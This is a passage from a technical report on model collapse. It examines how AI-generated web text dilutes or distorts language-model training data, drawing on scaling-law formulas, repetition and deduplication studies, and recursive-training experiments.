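The second term comes from the missing items, and more of the same AI text cannot reduce it. With β = 1.5 and k = 1,000, the missing items make up about 2.4% of the original distribution, and progress stops after roughly k^β examples, or about 32,000. These are order-of-magnitude estimates because the formulas leave out constant factors.

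A generating model can lose this rare content because its own training set was finite. If it learned from T₀ examples, its output omits content ranked beyond about T₀^(1/β). A second model trained on that output gains little from using many more than T₀ examples. Each further generation trained on the previous one's output adds another penalty of the same size. Common text-generation settings can also remove rare content by excluding improbable words.

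AI text may instead still contain rare items, but less often than human text does. Error then keeps falling as data grows, but more slowly. If human text has an exponent of 1.5 and AI text has an exponent of 2, halving the error takes 16 times as much data instead of 8 times. Dohmatob and colleagues describe the AI exponent as smaller than the human one, but their formula gives slower progress only if it is larger.

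### What a small share of real data can restore

Adding real text can end the plateau in this model. Suppose a share π of the T training examples is real and the rest is AI text cut off at rank k. Error stops falling at about k^β examples, as before, but starts falling again at about k^β/π. After that, it follows the original power law as if the learner had only the πT real examples. With 10% real data, the training set has to grow about tenfold from the start of the plateau before error falls again, and with 1%, about a hundredfold.

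During the plateau, the learner picks up some rare items from the real data, but too few to reduce the error noticeably. The AI-generated examples keep repeating items the learner has already learned, which is a case of dilution.

A developer might try to save money by collecting only the content that the AI text lacks. Dohmatob and colleagues found that this restores the power law if the new data begins almost exactly where the AI text ends. If it begins at twice the cut-off rank, the items in between are still missing and the plateau remains. The developer would therefore have to know which content is missing, which is hard to find out for something as varied as the web.

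In the same model, AI text can also help a developer that has much less real data than the plateau point. AI examples then reduce error almost as well as real ones, because they include common items the learner hasn't yet seen. A small organisation could therefore benefit from text that wouldn't help a laboratory with much more real data.

These results assume that each item has one correct answer and that the AI text always gives it. These assumptions fit arithmetic fairly well, since models may omit hard cases but a checker can confirm the rest. They fit ordinary prose less well, because many words could come next and a model has to learn how probable each one is. If AI text gets those probabilities wrong, a model trained on a fixed mixture of real and AI text learns the mixture's probabilities. Dohmatob and colleagues acknowledge that the error then can't fall below the distance between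 the mixture and real text.

### When a fixed share of AI text creates a loss floor

*Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng, Subramonian and Kempe, calculates a loss floor for linear regression. Real examples follow one set of weights, w₁, and synthetic examples follow another, w₂, so the synthetic examples contain a consistent error that averaging won't remove.

Let p be the share of synthetic examples. With a very large training set, the best fit to the mixture is the weighted average

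(1 − p)w₁ + pw₂ = w₁ + p(w₂ − w₁)

The fitted weights miss the true ones by p times the difference between the two sources. Squaring that gap gives the floor. For n examples and d weights, the total error is approximately

σ²d/n + p²c²

Here σ² is the noise variance, and c² is the average squared difference between the two sources' noise-free answers to the same question. More data reduces the first term but not the second.

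The abstract of *Strong Model Collapse* states that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from helping. *Context Collapse* (2026) puts the figure at 0.1%. In this model, any fixed share above zero creates an error floor, so neither number is a threshold, and the height of the floor matters more. If σ² and c² both equal 1, a 10% share gives a floor of 0.01, which equals the remaining sampling error at 100 examples per weight. A 1% share gives a floor of 0.0001, and the sampling error falls to that level only at 10,000 examples per weight. With far fewer examples than these, the synthetic data makes little difference.

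The floor rises with the square of the AI share, so quadrupling the share from 6% to 24% raises the floor sixteenfold. The factor-of-two uncertainty in web surveys of the AI share therefore becomes a factor of four in the floor. The value of c² for web text adds further uncertainty because it can't be inferred from the share of AI pages.

Giving synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the floor unless their weight approaches zero as the training set grows. Using a larger model doesn't reliably help either. In a simplified neural network, synthetic data generally harmed larger models more when it differed substantially from the real data. The theory predicts that this can reverse once the model has more parameters than training examples, but even then the floor doesn't disappear entirely.

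The result depends on c² staying constant, and it might not. Suppose each generation trains on a mixture with the same share of real data, and its output becomes the synthetic data for the next. The mismatch c² is then the previous model's error. If Ē is the error from sampling alone, the new error is about Ē + p² times the old one, which settles at

Ē / (1 − p²)

The error is about 6% above Ē at a synthetic share of 24%, and about five times Ē at 90%. In both cases it keeps falling as the training sets grow, with no permanent floor. As the synthetic share approaches 100%, however, the error increases by about Ē with every generation.

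*Strong Model Collapse* gives reasons to doubt that developers could rely on this method, which requires a lot of real data, repeated training and a way to tell real from synthetic examples. In an experiment with half real data and five rounds, the method restored the rate of improvement but did worse than training on the real half alone. The formula alone predicts that the mixture would do better, because halving the data doubles the sampling error. Perhaps the rounds reused the same real examples, which would make their errors add up instead of averaging out.

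On the web, c² would probably fall only partly as models improve, because the mistakes in pages written by older models stay online. A developer who used only recent AI text would avoid some of those mistakes but lose the older human text that lowers p the most.

### How one real data point can prevent collapse

Jangjoo and colleagues found that a small amount of real data can stop a model from losing all variety. In the coin example, the model trains each time on many of its own tosses plus one toss of the real coin. Even if its own tosses are all heads, the real coin will eventually land tails. The next model then gives tails a small probability, so the process can't get stuck at 0% or 100%.

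The real data point must be added in every generation. A single real toss at the beginning would have no lasting effect, because later models would be trained only on samples descended from it. Jangjoo and colleagues showed that a prior, a built-in preference for some parameter values, can also prevent collapse in certain models. For a model of random counts, the prior they tried did not prevent collapse, but a small amount of outside data did.

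Physical Review Letters published the work in 2026. King's College London announced in *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI 'Data Cannibalism'* (2026) that one data point could prevent collapse "in all cases". The preprint makes the more cautious claim that the effect depends on the details of the model, the prior and the outside data. According to King's College London, the researchers saw similar behaviour in restricted Boltzmann machines, a simple type of neural network, and hope to test larger networks.

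A small amount of outside data prevents collapse in this sense, but the model's accuracy still depends on how much of that data it gets. The formula for long-run behaviour implies that, with one real toss per generation, a model of a fair coin is equally likely to estimate any chance of heads between 0% and 100%. Its estimate keeps moving among those values and never settles at 50%. With 50 real tosses per generation, the estimate would typically be within about five percentage points of the truth.

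### Why selection adds information

A verifier can supply outside information without supplying new text. Suppose a model's answers are correct with probability a. The verifier accepts correct answers with probability s and wrong ones with probability f. The share of accepted answers that are correct is

as / (as + (1 − a)f)

Selection multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by s/f, where s is the fraction of correct answers the checker accepts and f is the fraction of incorrect answers it accepts. If 3% of a model's proofs are valid, and a checker accepts 95% of valid proofs and 1% of invalid ones, about 75% of the accepted proofs are valid. If the checker accepted valid and invalid proofs at the same rate, only about 3% of the accepted proofs would be valid, however many it rejected.

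When a model judges its own answers, s/f exceeds 1 only to the extent that the model can recognise its mistakes. If it accepts wrong answers as often as correct ones, s/f is 1 and the model learns nothing from judging them.

Theory on verifying synthetic data is more recent than theory on replacing real data with it. *Strong Model Collapse* noted in 2024 that researchers had proposed ways to filter synthetic data but had not rigorously established how well those methods worked. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* cites a 2025 proof that sufficiently effective verification can reduce collapse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) treats short-term improvement and long-term convergence as separate questions, and a simple calculation shows why their answers can differ.

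Suppose 90% of a model's answers are correct, 9% contain mistakes that a verifier always rejects, and 1% contain a mistake that it always accepts. The verifier also wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers. If each new model trains only on the previous model's accepted answers and reproduces their proportions, accuracy rises to 98.8% after one round. But the undetected mistake's share grows every round, because the verifier never rejects it and does reject some correct answers. After 50 rounds, accuracy is about 87%, lower than at the start.

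A verifier can only accept outputs that the generator produces. If one attempt in a million solves a problem, the developer needs about a million attempts for each accepted solution. If the model can no longer produce the relevant idea, more attempts won't recover it. Selection can make common answers more reliable without restoring the rare ones the model has lost.

*Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a result that biased selection can accelerate collapse. For example, discarding the most unusual tenth of samples from a Gaussian reduces its variance by about 38% in one round. With 100 samples per generation, sampling error alone would take about 47 generations to reduce it as much. People who post only the most conventional chatbot answers may therefore keep errors off the web but also narrow its content.

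### Which definition of collapse each result addresses

These theorems seem to conflict partly because they use different definitions of "model collapse". Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight. Gerstgrasser and colleagues identified four broader uses of the term: error that grows without limit, output that shrinks to a few types, output that becomes uniformly random, and the amplification of earlier models' mistakes. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) defines collapse broadly as any decline in performance when successive models train on more synthetic data.

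| Meaning of "collapse" | What the mathematics establishes |
|---|---|
| Error grows without limit | It does in linear regression if each generation replaces the data, and doesn't if the data accumulates (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*) |
| All variety disappears | It does when simple models train by maximum likelihood only on their own output; one real example per generation can prevent it (Jangjoo and colleagues) |
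| Rare content disappears | It does when a finite sample misses an item and no outside data restores it (Shumailov and colleagues) |
| More data helps less or stops helping | Missing content can cause a plateau (Dohmatob and colleagues), and consistently wrong examples can create a floor (*Strong Model Collapse*) |
| Error rises at all | It can, even when data accumulates and the total error remains limited (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*) |

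The results on missing content and fixed synthetic shares are the most relevant to the four-link argument. The accumulation result doesn't contradict them, because it puts an upper limit on the error but doesn't show that more data will reduce it.

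## Theory and experiments on what an extra training token adds

The theorems about missing and mistaken content establish that a loss curve can flatten, but they don't quantify what one more token of web text adds to a language model. To measure that, researchers can define "information gained per token" as the fall in loss on held-out text for each token added to the training set. Engineers use "information" differently, to mean how hard a text is to predict. A page of random digits contains a lot of information in that sense, but training on it won't help a model predict anything else.

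Loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token, so when loss falls by 0.01, p typically rises by about 1% of its previous value.

### The slope of the scaling law

Only one term of the Chinchilla formula, B/D^β, depends on the number of training tokens D. Its derivative gives the fall in loss per added token:

−dL/dD = βB / D^(β+1)

This is the remaining data penalty multiplied by β/D. The value of a token therefore falls for two reasons as the training set grows: there is less penalty left to remove, and each token is a smaller fraction of the whole. With the corrected constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the formula gives these values:

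| Tokens already read | Fall in loss from the next 100 billion | Extra tokens needed to lower the loss by 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 0.0029 | 33 billion |
| 2 trillion | 0.0012 | 85 billion |
| 4 trillion | 0.00046 | 220 billion |
| 8 trillion | 0.00018 | 580 billion |
| 16 trillion | 0.00007 | 1.5 trillion |

As a training set grows from one trillion to 16 trillion tokens, the value of an additional token falls by a factor of 44, while the gain from doubling the data falls only from 0.019 to 0.007. Both figures are for clean text, and it is still unknown whether AI-generated text makes the value of a token fall faster.

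Every row of the table is an extrapolation, since the Chinchilla runs used 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate β with a standard error of 0.02, so each doubling of the data removes roughly 21% to 23% of the data penalty, compared with 18% under the original value of β. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, finds that the choice of formula, training setup and fitting method can change a paper's conclusions. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) is more reassuring, but it confirms the advice on balancing model size against data, which can hold even if the exact slope is wrong. On one collection of training runs in *Skaling* (2026), a formula in which model size and data interact had less than half the Chinchilla formula's error when extrapolating to more data.

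### Reading the same text again

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a model reads each token once. When developers run short of text, they train on what they have repeatedly. Repetition is a useful test case for dilution because a second pass contains no new text.

Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters to find out what those extra passes are worth. They replaced D with a number of effective tokens:

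effective tokens = U + U × r\* × (1 − e^(−r/r\*))

Three extra passes over U unique tokens give 3.7U effective tokens out of 4U read, so almost nothing is lost. Fifteen extra passes give 10.5U out of 16U. The fitted constant r\*, about 15, limits the total to 16U effective tokens, however many passes are made. In one comparison, a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained for four passes over 44 billion tokens, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than that of the same model trained for one pass over 178 billion tokens.

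In this formula extra passes can become worthless but never harmful. Real models do get worse if they train for too many passes, because they overfit, meaning that they memorise their training text and predict other text less well. Muennighoff and colleagues acknowledged that their formula underestimates the loss in those cases. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, counted repeated tokens in full in the data term and added a separate penalty for overfitting. The simplest version is

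L = E + A/N^α + B/(U(1 + r))^β + P × r × N/U

where P is a fitted constant. The penalty is largest for big models with little unique text. In a fuller version that fits better, the damage also grows faster than in proportion to the number of extra passes. Lovelace and colleagues fitted these formulas to hundreds of models with up to 1 billion parameters and 16 passes.

Another pass stops helping when it adds as much to the penalty as it removes from the data term. For the simplest version, this happens at

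(1 + r)^(1+β) = βB × U^(1−β) / (P × N)

If the unique text stays the same and the model doubles in size, the best number of passes falls by about 40% (with the corrected β). Extra computation should therefore go mostly into a larger model trained for fewer passes. Lovelace and colleagues tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a fixed amount of computation. The Chinchilla formula gave 700 million parameters and 10 passes as the best choice, Muennighoff's gave 950 million parameters and 7 passes, and Lovelace's gave 2.2 billion parameters and 3 passes. The model trained with Lovelace's settings had the lowest loss, 0.14 below the one trained with Chinchilla's.

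Muennighoff and colleagues had given roughly the opposite advice, to favour extra passes over a larger model. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to the constants for single-pass training, which Muennighoff's team had taken from the Chinchilla runs instead of fitting them to its own runs. Those constants explained 71% of the variation in the team's single-pass runs. Refitted constants explained 99%, and with them the two analyses agree.

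### Pricing a repeated token directly

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repeated tokens without relying on a fitted formula. They trained models of each size for one pass over various amounts of fresh text, then used the results to find how much fresh text would have given the same loss as each run on repeated text. If two passes over 1 billion tokens end at the same loss as one pass over 1.9 billion, each repeated token is worth 0.9 of a fresh one.

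By this measure, a second pass was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as the same amount of fresh text in every setting they tried. The average value of a repeated token fell below half that of a fresh one after four or five passes for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten passes at 300 tokens per parameter. In about a quarter of the repeated runs that they could compare with a single pass over the same text, the extra passes raised the final loss.

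Earlier studies had disagreed about whether larger models tolerate less repetition. Chai and Xiong found that the answer depends on what the researcher holds constant. When every model had the same billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to about 4 for one with 2 billion. That is a drop of about 30% per doubling, somewhat less than the 40% from the simple formula above. When the amount of unique text grew with the model, the best number stayed near four on ordinary web text. The extra loss from repeating a whole training set depended mainly on

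z = (number of passes − 1) × parameters / unique tokens

How text is repeated also matters. Training on each part of the text several times in a row raised loss far more than spreading the passes out. Concentrating the same number of repeats on fewer documents raised it slightly. Computer code, the most predictable of seven kinds of text, tolerated the least repetition, and books tolerated the most. If AI prose is more predictable than human prose, it may also tolerate less repetition, but Chai and Xiong didn't test this. Their models had at most 2 billion parameters and trained without weight decay, a standard defence against overfitting that pulls parameters towards zero.

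These figures apply to pretraining. In fine-tuning on long worked solutions, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that several passes over a small dataset can beat a single pass over a larger one with the same amount of training.

### Good text twice or poor text once

A developer who distrusts part of a web crawl can drop it and train on the rest more times. Whether this helps depends on how much worse the dropped text is. In *InfoLaw*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used two quality classifiers to rank the documents in a Common Crawl collection of 3.7 trillion tokens, then trained models on mixtures with different proportions of the top-ranked documents.

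They modelled training as the accumulation of information. Each quality group has a density, the information per unique token, and the amount a model takes from the group levels off as it rereads it. They fitted the densities to 27 runs with models of up to 1.2 billion parameters, and loss followed

L = 3.7373 × information^(−0.0441)

The loss here is measured on five benchmarks instead of general text, so the densities measure usefulness for those benchmarks. Doubling the information lowers this loss by about 3%. The fitted formula predicted the results of larger runs, up to 7 billion parameters and 425 billion tokens, with an average error of 0.15%.

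For a model with 2.5 billion parameters, the best mixture found took 99% of its tokens from the top fifth of documents. It repeated the best 5% ten times and the next 15% about three times, and it beat the four other mixtures in the comparison. But in another comparison, a model that repeated the best documents about 16 times did as well at first as one that repeated them about 10 times, and then finished worse. On this evidence, new but mediocre text has little value to a developer who can still repeat good text a few times. AI text that a quality classifier ranks low would then do little damage, because the developer wouldn't use it, so the greater risk is AI text that the classifier ranks high.

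### Extracting more from a fixed amount of text

The value of a token also depends on the training method. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) asked how low the loss could go with only 200 million tokens and no limit on computation. Under standard settings, adding parameters or passes over the data eventually made the model worse. A model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even with the number of passes tuned for each.

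They then increased weight decay, to about 30 times the usual strength for the largest models. Loss now kept falling as the model grew, approximately as

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. Even an infinitely large model would therefore stop at 3.43. Training several models separately and averaging their predictions gave a lower limit: 3.34 for models with 300 million parameters, and 3.27 after further tuning. By their estimate, the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the best combination of these techniques. A single small model trained to imitate eight averaged ones kept 83% of the benefit from averaging, so a developer doesn't have to run all eight afterwards.

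Lovelace and colleagues found part of the same effect. Strong weight decay cut their overfitting penalty by about 70%, though it raised the loss of models trained on their text only once. These results mean that a fall in learning per token depends on the training method as well as on the web's text. Standard training leaves a lot unlearned, and a developer can recover some of it with more computation. How much a leading laboratory could recover is unclear, because the 5.17 figure compares estimated limits that no finite model reaches, and the estimates come from a training set 75,000 times smaller than one of 15 trillion tokens.

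### Different texts with the same meaning

Ordinary deduplication misses AI text that rewords what other pages already cover. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) argues that such rewordings act more like exact copies as models improve.

Kazdan and colleagues' first experiment measured gradients. A document's gradient is the list of small changes to a model's parameters that would make the model predict that document better. If two documents' gradients point the same way, training on the second mostly repeats the changes made by training on the first. They altered 1,000 educational web texts while keeping their meaning, by translating them into Chinese, French or German, dropping 5% of the words, swapping some characters or capitalising every other letter. They then compared each text's gradient with that of its altered version, using pairs of unrelated English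 texts as a baseline.

In weak models, the gradients of a text and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English texts. The gradients depended mainly on surface features such as language and capital letters. In stronger models, the gradients of different versions of the same text were consistently more alike than those of unrelated texts. This change appeared during training and took fewer steps in larger models. But the altered texts were translations and damaged copies, which are closer duplicates than an AI-written article that covers the same subject with different examples.

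In the second experiment, Kazdan and colleagues looked for near-duplicates in FineWeb-Edu, a public collection of educational web pages that had already been deduplicated. They converted about 190 million documents into embeddings, drew samples of between 10,000 and 100 million, and measured how similar each document was to its nearest neighbour. Some increase in similarity is inevitable as a sample grows, because each document has more possible neighbours. Up to about a million documents, similarity rose as a simple power law predicts. Above 10 million it rose much faster, so a large training set contains more near-duplicates than a small sample would suggest.

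They repeated this with Recycling-the-Web, a collection of 44 million documents that a language model produced, and the departure from the power law came at a sample size about one-tenth as large. This is the most direct evidence here that AI text contains less variety per document. But it comes from a single collection, which developers made deliberately by rewriting web pages. Unselected AI text, which comes from many models and millions of users' prompts, could be more or less varied.

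For the third experiment, they trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on documents drawn at random from pools of 100,000 to 100 million. Small pools barely affected the smallest models but raised the loss of larger ones more and more steeply. A developer who tested a training set only on small models would therefore overestimate how well the full-sized model would perform. With a correction for pool size, they predicted the losses to within 0.8% on average, and to within 0.9% when they estimated pool size from the embeddings.

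This experiment used exact copies because models small enough for the researchers to train don't yet treat rewordings as duplicates. Kazdan and colleagues call exact copies a worst-case substitute for rewordings. Using them leaves the central claim untested in training, since an exact copy is a duplicate for a model of any size. The larger models in the experiment also read more documents from the same pool and so saw each one more often, which alone would make Chai and Xiong's z rise steeply. The gradient measurements support the idea that better models recognise more duplicates, but no one has yet shown that this recognition raises a large model's loss.

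### Counting the distinct documents

Kazdan and colleagues also derived a formula for how many independent documents a redundant collection is equivalent to. Suppose n documents express K distinct meanings, all equally common. Each document then shares its meaning with about (n − 1)/K others. Let ρ be the similarity between the gradients of two documents with the same meaning, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The effective number of documents is

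n_eff = n / (1 + ρ(n − 1)/K)

With 1 billion documents, 100 million meanings and ρ = 0.5, each document has about ten others with the same meaning. The denominator is 1 + 0.5 × 10 = 6, so the billion documents are equivalent to about 167 million independent ones. Another billion documents expressing the same meanings would raise that only to about 182 million, and the limit is K/ρ, or 200 million. A better model has a higher ρ, so the same billion documents are equivalent to fewer independent ones, falling from 500 million at ρ = 0.1 to 100 million at ρ = 0.9.

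The quantity n_eff counts independent gradients at a single moment in training, not effective tokens. The two differ because a model doesn't learn everything in a document from one pass. If a training set contained every document exactly twice, the second copies would add no independent gradients, yet Chai and Xiong found that a second pass is worth nearly as much as fresh text. Careful rewordings can add more than repetition. Yu and Xiong (2026), in *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling*, got 3.4 to 5.2 times as many effective tokens from a mixture with faithful rewrites as from plain repetition.

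The formula is also misleading when a few meanings are very common, as they probably are in automatically generated pages. Kazdan and colleagues then replace K with 1/Σw², where w is each meaning's share of the documents. Suppose 10% of a billion documents repeat a single meaning and the other 900 million are all unique. K is then only about 100, and n_eff at ρ = 0.5 is only about 200. A few AI rewordings of a rarely covered fact may therefore help a model learn it, but the ten-thousandth version of a common fact is close to worthless.

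### An illustration of dilution

The scaling law gives a rough idea of how much worthless tokens would hurt a model's performance. Suppose a developer collects 15 trillion tokens and 24% of them teach the model nothing. The 24% is the Common Crawl estimate for August 2026. Using it here is pessimistic, since training sets also include older text and much AI text would teach the model something.

The developer has 11.4 trillion effective tokens. With the corrected constants, the data penalty rises from 0.0316 to 0.0349, so the loss rises by 0.0033. That is slightly under 0.2% of the total loss for a model of the usual proportions, but nearly half of what the developer would gain by doubling a clean training set. To get back to 15 trillion effective tokens, the developer needs 15/0.76 = 19.7 trillion tokens of the same mixture, or 1.32 times as many. Training a model of the same size then takes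 1.32 times the computation. Other shares give these results:

| Share of tokens that teach nothing | Effective tokens out of 15 trillion | Rise in loss | Tokens needed to compensate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 14.1 trillion | 0.0007 | 1.06 times as many |
| 24% | 11.4 trillion | 0.0033 | 1.32 times as many |
| 50% | 7.5 trillion | 0.0091 | 2 times as many |
| 74% | 3.9 trillion | 0.0201 | 3.8 times as many |

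The original Chinchilla constants give a rise of 0.0059 for the 24% case, so uncertainty in the constants changes the estimate by a factor of nearly two.

A constant share of worthless text causes only a one-time loss, because the amount of useful text still grows in proportion to the training set. If the next training set has 30 trillion tokens, the worthless share would have to rise from 24% to 62% for the developer to gain nothing.

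The damage is smaller if the developer can tell which tokens are worthless. Removing them leaves the loss unchanged and saves 24% of the computation. The developer could instead replace them by repeating 3.6 trillion of the good tokens. If each repeated token is worth 0.87 of a fresh one, the low end of Chai and Xiong's range, the total is about 14.5 trillion effective tokens, and the loss is only 0.0004 higher than if every token were fresh and good. Dilution is therefore mainly a problem when the worthless text is hard to identify or when the developer has already repeated the good text many times.

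### Why distortion breaks the estimate

The calculation assumes that AI text only reduces D. If AI text also changes what the model learns to predict, it raises the floor of the loss, which no number of effective tokens can represent. The formula in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) allows the floor to change. The paper studies web documents that a model deliberately rewrote, and its formula counts rewritten tokens in D the same way as natural ones. The share of rewrites instead changes E, the part of the loss that more data can't remove, because it changes how far the training text differs from the test text. E can rise because rewrites displace some of the natural text that resembles the test, or fall because they supply material that the natural text lacks.

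Suppose that AI text counts fully towards the 15 trillion tokens but raises E by 0.01. To return to the original loss, the developer has to cut the data penalty from 0.0316 to 0.0216. That takes about 42 trillion tokens, or 2.8 times as many, if the extra text doesn't raise E further. If E rises by 0.032, which is more than the entire 0.0316 penalty, no amount of the same mixture will restore the original loss.

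## Training experiments with unselected AI text

Training models on AI text can show whether that text only dilutes a training set or also distorts it. In the experiments closest to web contamination, one model generates text, a new model trains on that text without anyone checking it, and researchers measure how well the new model predicts text from the original source. The results depend heavily on whether the original text stays in the training set.

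### Training only on the previous model's output

Shumailov and colleagues started with OPT-125M, a 125-million-parameter model that Meta had pretrained. They fine-tuned it (trained it further) on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. They then cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens, had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, and fine-tuned the next model on this output. They continued for nine generations and ran the experiment five times.

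They measured perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 34 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. OPT-125M's perplexity on the Wikipedia articles was 115 before fine-tuning and 34 after. Training on generated text instead of the articles raised perplexity by 20 to 28 points, which is a rise in loss of about 0.46 to 0.60. The ninth-generation model answered a prompt about medieval church towers with a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

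These models still predicted the articles much better than OPT-125M had before any fine-tuning. At a perplexity of 54 to 62, they kept between half and three-fifths of the reduction in loss that fine-tuning on the real articles had produced. The researchers started later generations from whichever model did best on real articles, and they acknowledge that collapse could be more pronounced without this choice.

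The runs that kept a random tenth of the original articles lost little performance, but they also trained for ten passes over the data instead of five. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the longer training rather than from the original articles.

The models' output contained many repeated phrases, so the researchers tested whether repetition was causing the decline. When they penalised the models for repeating themselves, perplexity roughly doubled compared with the original runs. The penalty pushed the models towards less likely wording, which the next generation then learned.

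### How the generation method changes the result

A language model gives each possible next token a probability, and a separate rule uses these probabilities to pick one. Shumailov and colleagues used beam search, which builds several candidate texts at once and returns the most probable one. Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025) point out in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* that beam search tends to produce repetitive text and that developers rarely use it for open-ended writing.

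They ran a similar experiment with six rules on GPT-2 (117 million parameters) and the newer SmolLM2 (360 million). In each generation, they fine-tuned the original pretrained model on the previous generation's continuations of Wikipedia passages. The table gives the perplexity on human text after nine generations.

| How the model picks each token | GPT-2 (29 at the start) | SmolLM2 (13 at the start) |
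|---|---|---|
| Always the most probable token | 83 | 90 |
| Beam search | 78 | 89 |
| Random draw using the model's own probabilities | 59 | 15 |
| Random draw that slightly favours probable tokens | 45 | 24 |
| Random draw from the 50 most probable tokens | 48 | 19 |
| Random draw from the tokens that make up the top 95% of probability | 49 | 22 |

Beam search raised SmolLM2's perplexity to nearly seven times its original level, while sampling from the model's own probabilities raised it by only about 10%. Much of the damage in the original experiment may therefore come from beam search, which few people use to write web pages.

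However, no single sampling rule is safe for every model. Sampling from the full set of probabilities was the best method for SmolLM2 but the worst of the random methods for GPT-2, whose output became incoherent. Rules that exclude improbable tokens or make them less likely mostly caused a loss of variety instead. When sampling slightly favoured probable tokens, SmolLM2's score on a measure of varied wording fell from 83 to 24 over nine generations, compared with 89 for human text.

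### Keeping the old text

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* also tested replacement and accumulation on small language models trained from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories. Each model then generated a new collection of the same size for its successor. The losses below are for the first model and for the fourth under each design.

| Parameters | First model | Fourth model, old text replaced | Fourth model, old text kept |
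|---|---|---|---|
| 9 million | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

When the old text was kept, loss fell slightly for every model, even though earlier models had generated three-quarters of the fourth model's training set. The way the text was generated also no longer mattered much. With a setting that strongly favours probable tokens, the 9-million-parameter model's loss reached 5.82 by the fourth generation if the old text was discarded, but only 1.75 if it was kept.

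GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" text in this experiment was itself AI-generated. The results concern what happens when models repeatedly copy a source, and they can't show what a model loses when AI text replaces human text.

The falling losses also don't show that the generated stories were good training material, because the fourth model trained on four times as much text as the first, and longer training lowers loss by itself. The researchers controlled for this only in the replacement design, where they let the fully synthetic set grow to the same size. In that test, loss for the smallest model rose to 2.18, compared with 2.39 when the set stayed a constant size.

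Some further runs with the same 9-million-parameter model give an idea of how much the generated stories were worth:

| Training text | Loss |
|---|---|
| One-fifth of the original stories, read once | 2.56 |
| The same fifth plus three generated sets of equal size, read once | 2.28 |
| The same fifth, read three times | 1.99 |
| All the original stories, read once | 1.82 |

Two more passes over the original stories lowered loss about twice as much as adding three sets of generated stories. If a second and third pass are each worth about as much as fresh text, as repetition experiments suggest, the three generated sets together were worth about 0.7 of a fresh fifth. Each generated story was therefore worth roughly a quarter as much as a new original story. This is a crude estimate from a few runs with a tiny model, but it suggests that the generated text mostly diluted the training set. If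 it had mainly distorted what the model learned, adding it should have raised the loss.

### Holding the amount of training constant

A developer with a fixed budget can't train on all the text that accumulates. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) added a design in which all the old text stays available but each new model trains on a random sample of constant size. By the tenth model, about a tenth of the sample comes from the original source.

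With this limit, loss rose more than when models trained on all the accumulated text, but more slowly than when each generation replaced the old text, and it usually levelled off. The pattern held in all five settings the researchers tried, including pretraining on TinyStories and fine-tuning on instructions. They describe the decline in performance as gradual.

They also compared replacement and accumulation on much larger models than earlier studies had. They fine-tuned three versions of Google's Gemma 2, with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on about 12,500 examples of following instructions. As with smaller models, replacing the examples with generated ones made all three versions worse over successive rounds, while adding generated examples to the originals did not. But fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so these runs can't show what would happen if the pretraining text itself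 became contaminated.

Kazdan and colleagues also found that a small amount of synthetic data lowered loss when real data were scarce, but any amount raised it when real data were plentiful. The leading laboratories are closer to having plentiful real data for common subjects, though they may be closer to scarcity for rare languages and specialised fields.

The web grows in the way the accumulation design assumes, but it is less clear whether training sets do. Meta trained its first Llama model on 1.4 trillion tokens, its second on 2 trillion and its third on 15 trillion, which fits accumulation better than a sample of constant size. If developers can't keep increasing the number of tokens, the constant-sample design becomes the better guide. The replacement design doesn't resemble the web or the way developers build training sets.

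In both of the more realistic designs, the amount of original text is fixed, so AI text already makes up half of what is available to the second model. In this respect they are harsher than the web, where AI text still appears on a minority of pages and people keep adding pages of their own.

### Models that train on one another's output

A web crawl contains text from many companies' models. Vu, Reeves and Wenger simulated this in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (2026), using two models that shared a public pool of generated text. They fine-tuned one on science questions, the other on school mathematics, and both on some text from books. In each later generation, both models added output to the pool, and each trained on 12,500 examples drawn from its own original data and the pool.

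The largest models in the experiment were two copies of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The table shows how their losses changed over eight generations.

| Share of later training data from the pool | Science model on science | Maths model on maths | Science model on maths | Maths model on science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 1.8 to 2.1 | 3.5 to 3.8 |
| Half | 2.4 to 2.5 | 1.0 to 1.0 | 1.8 to 1.2 | 3.5 to 2.6 |
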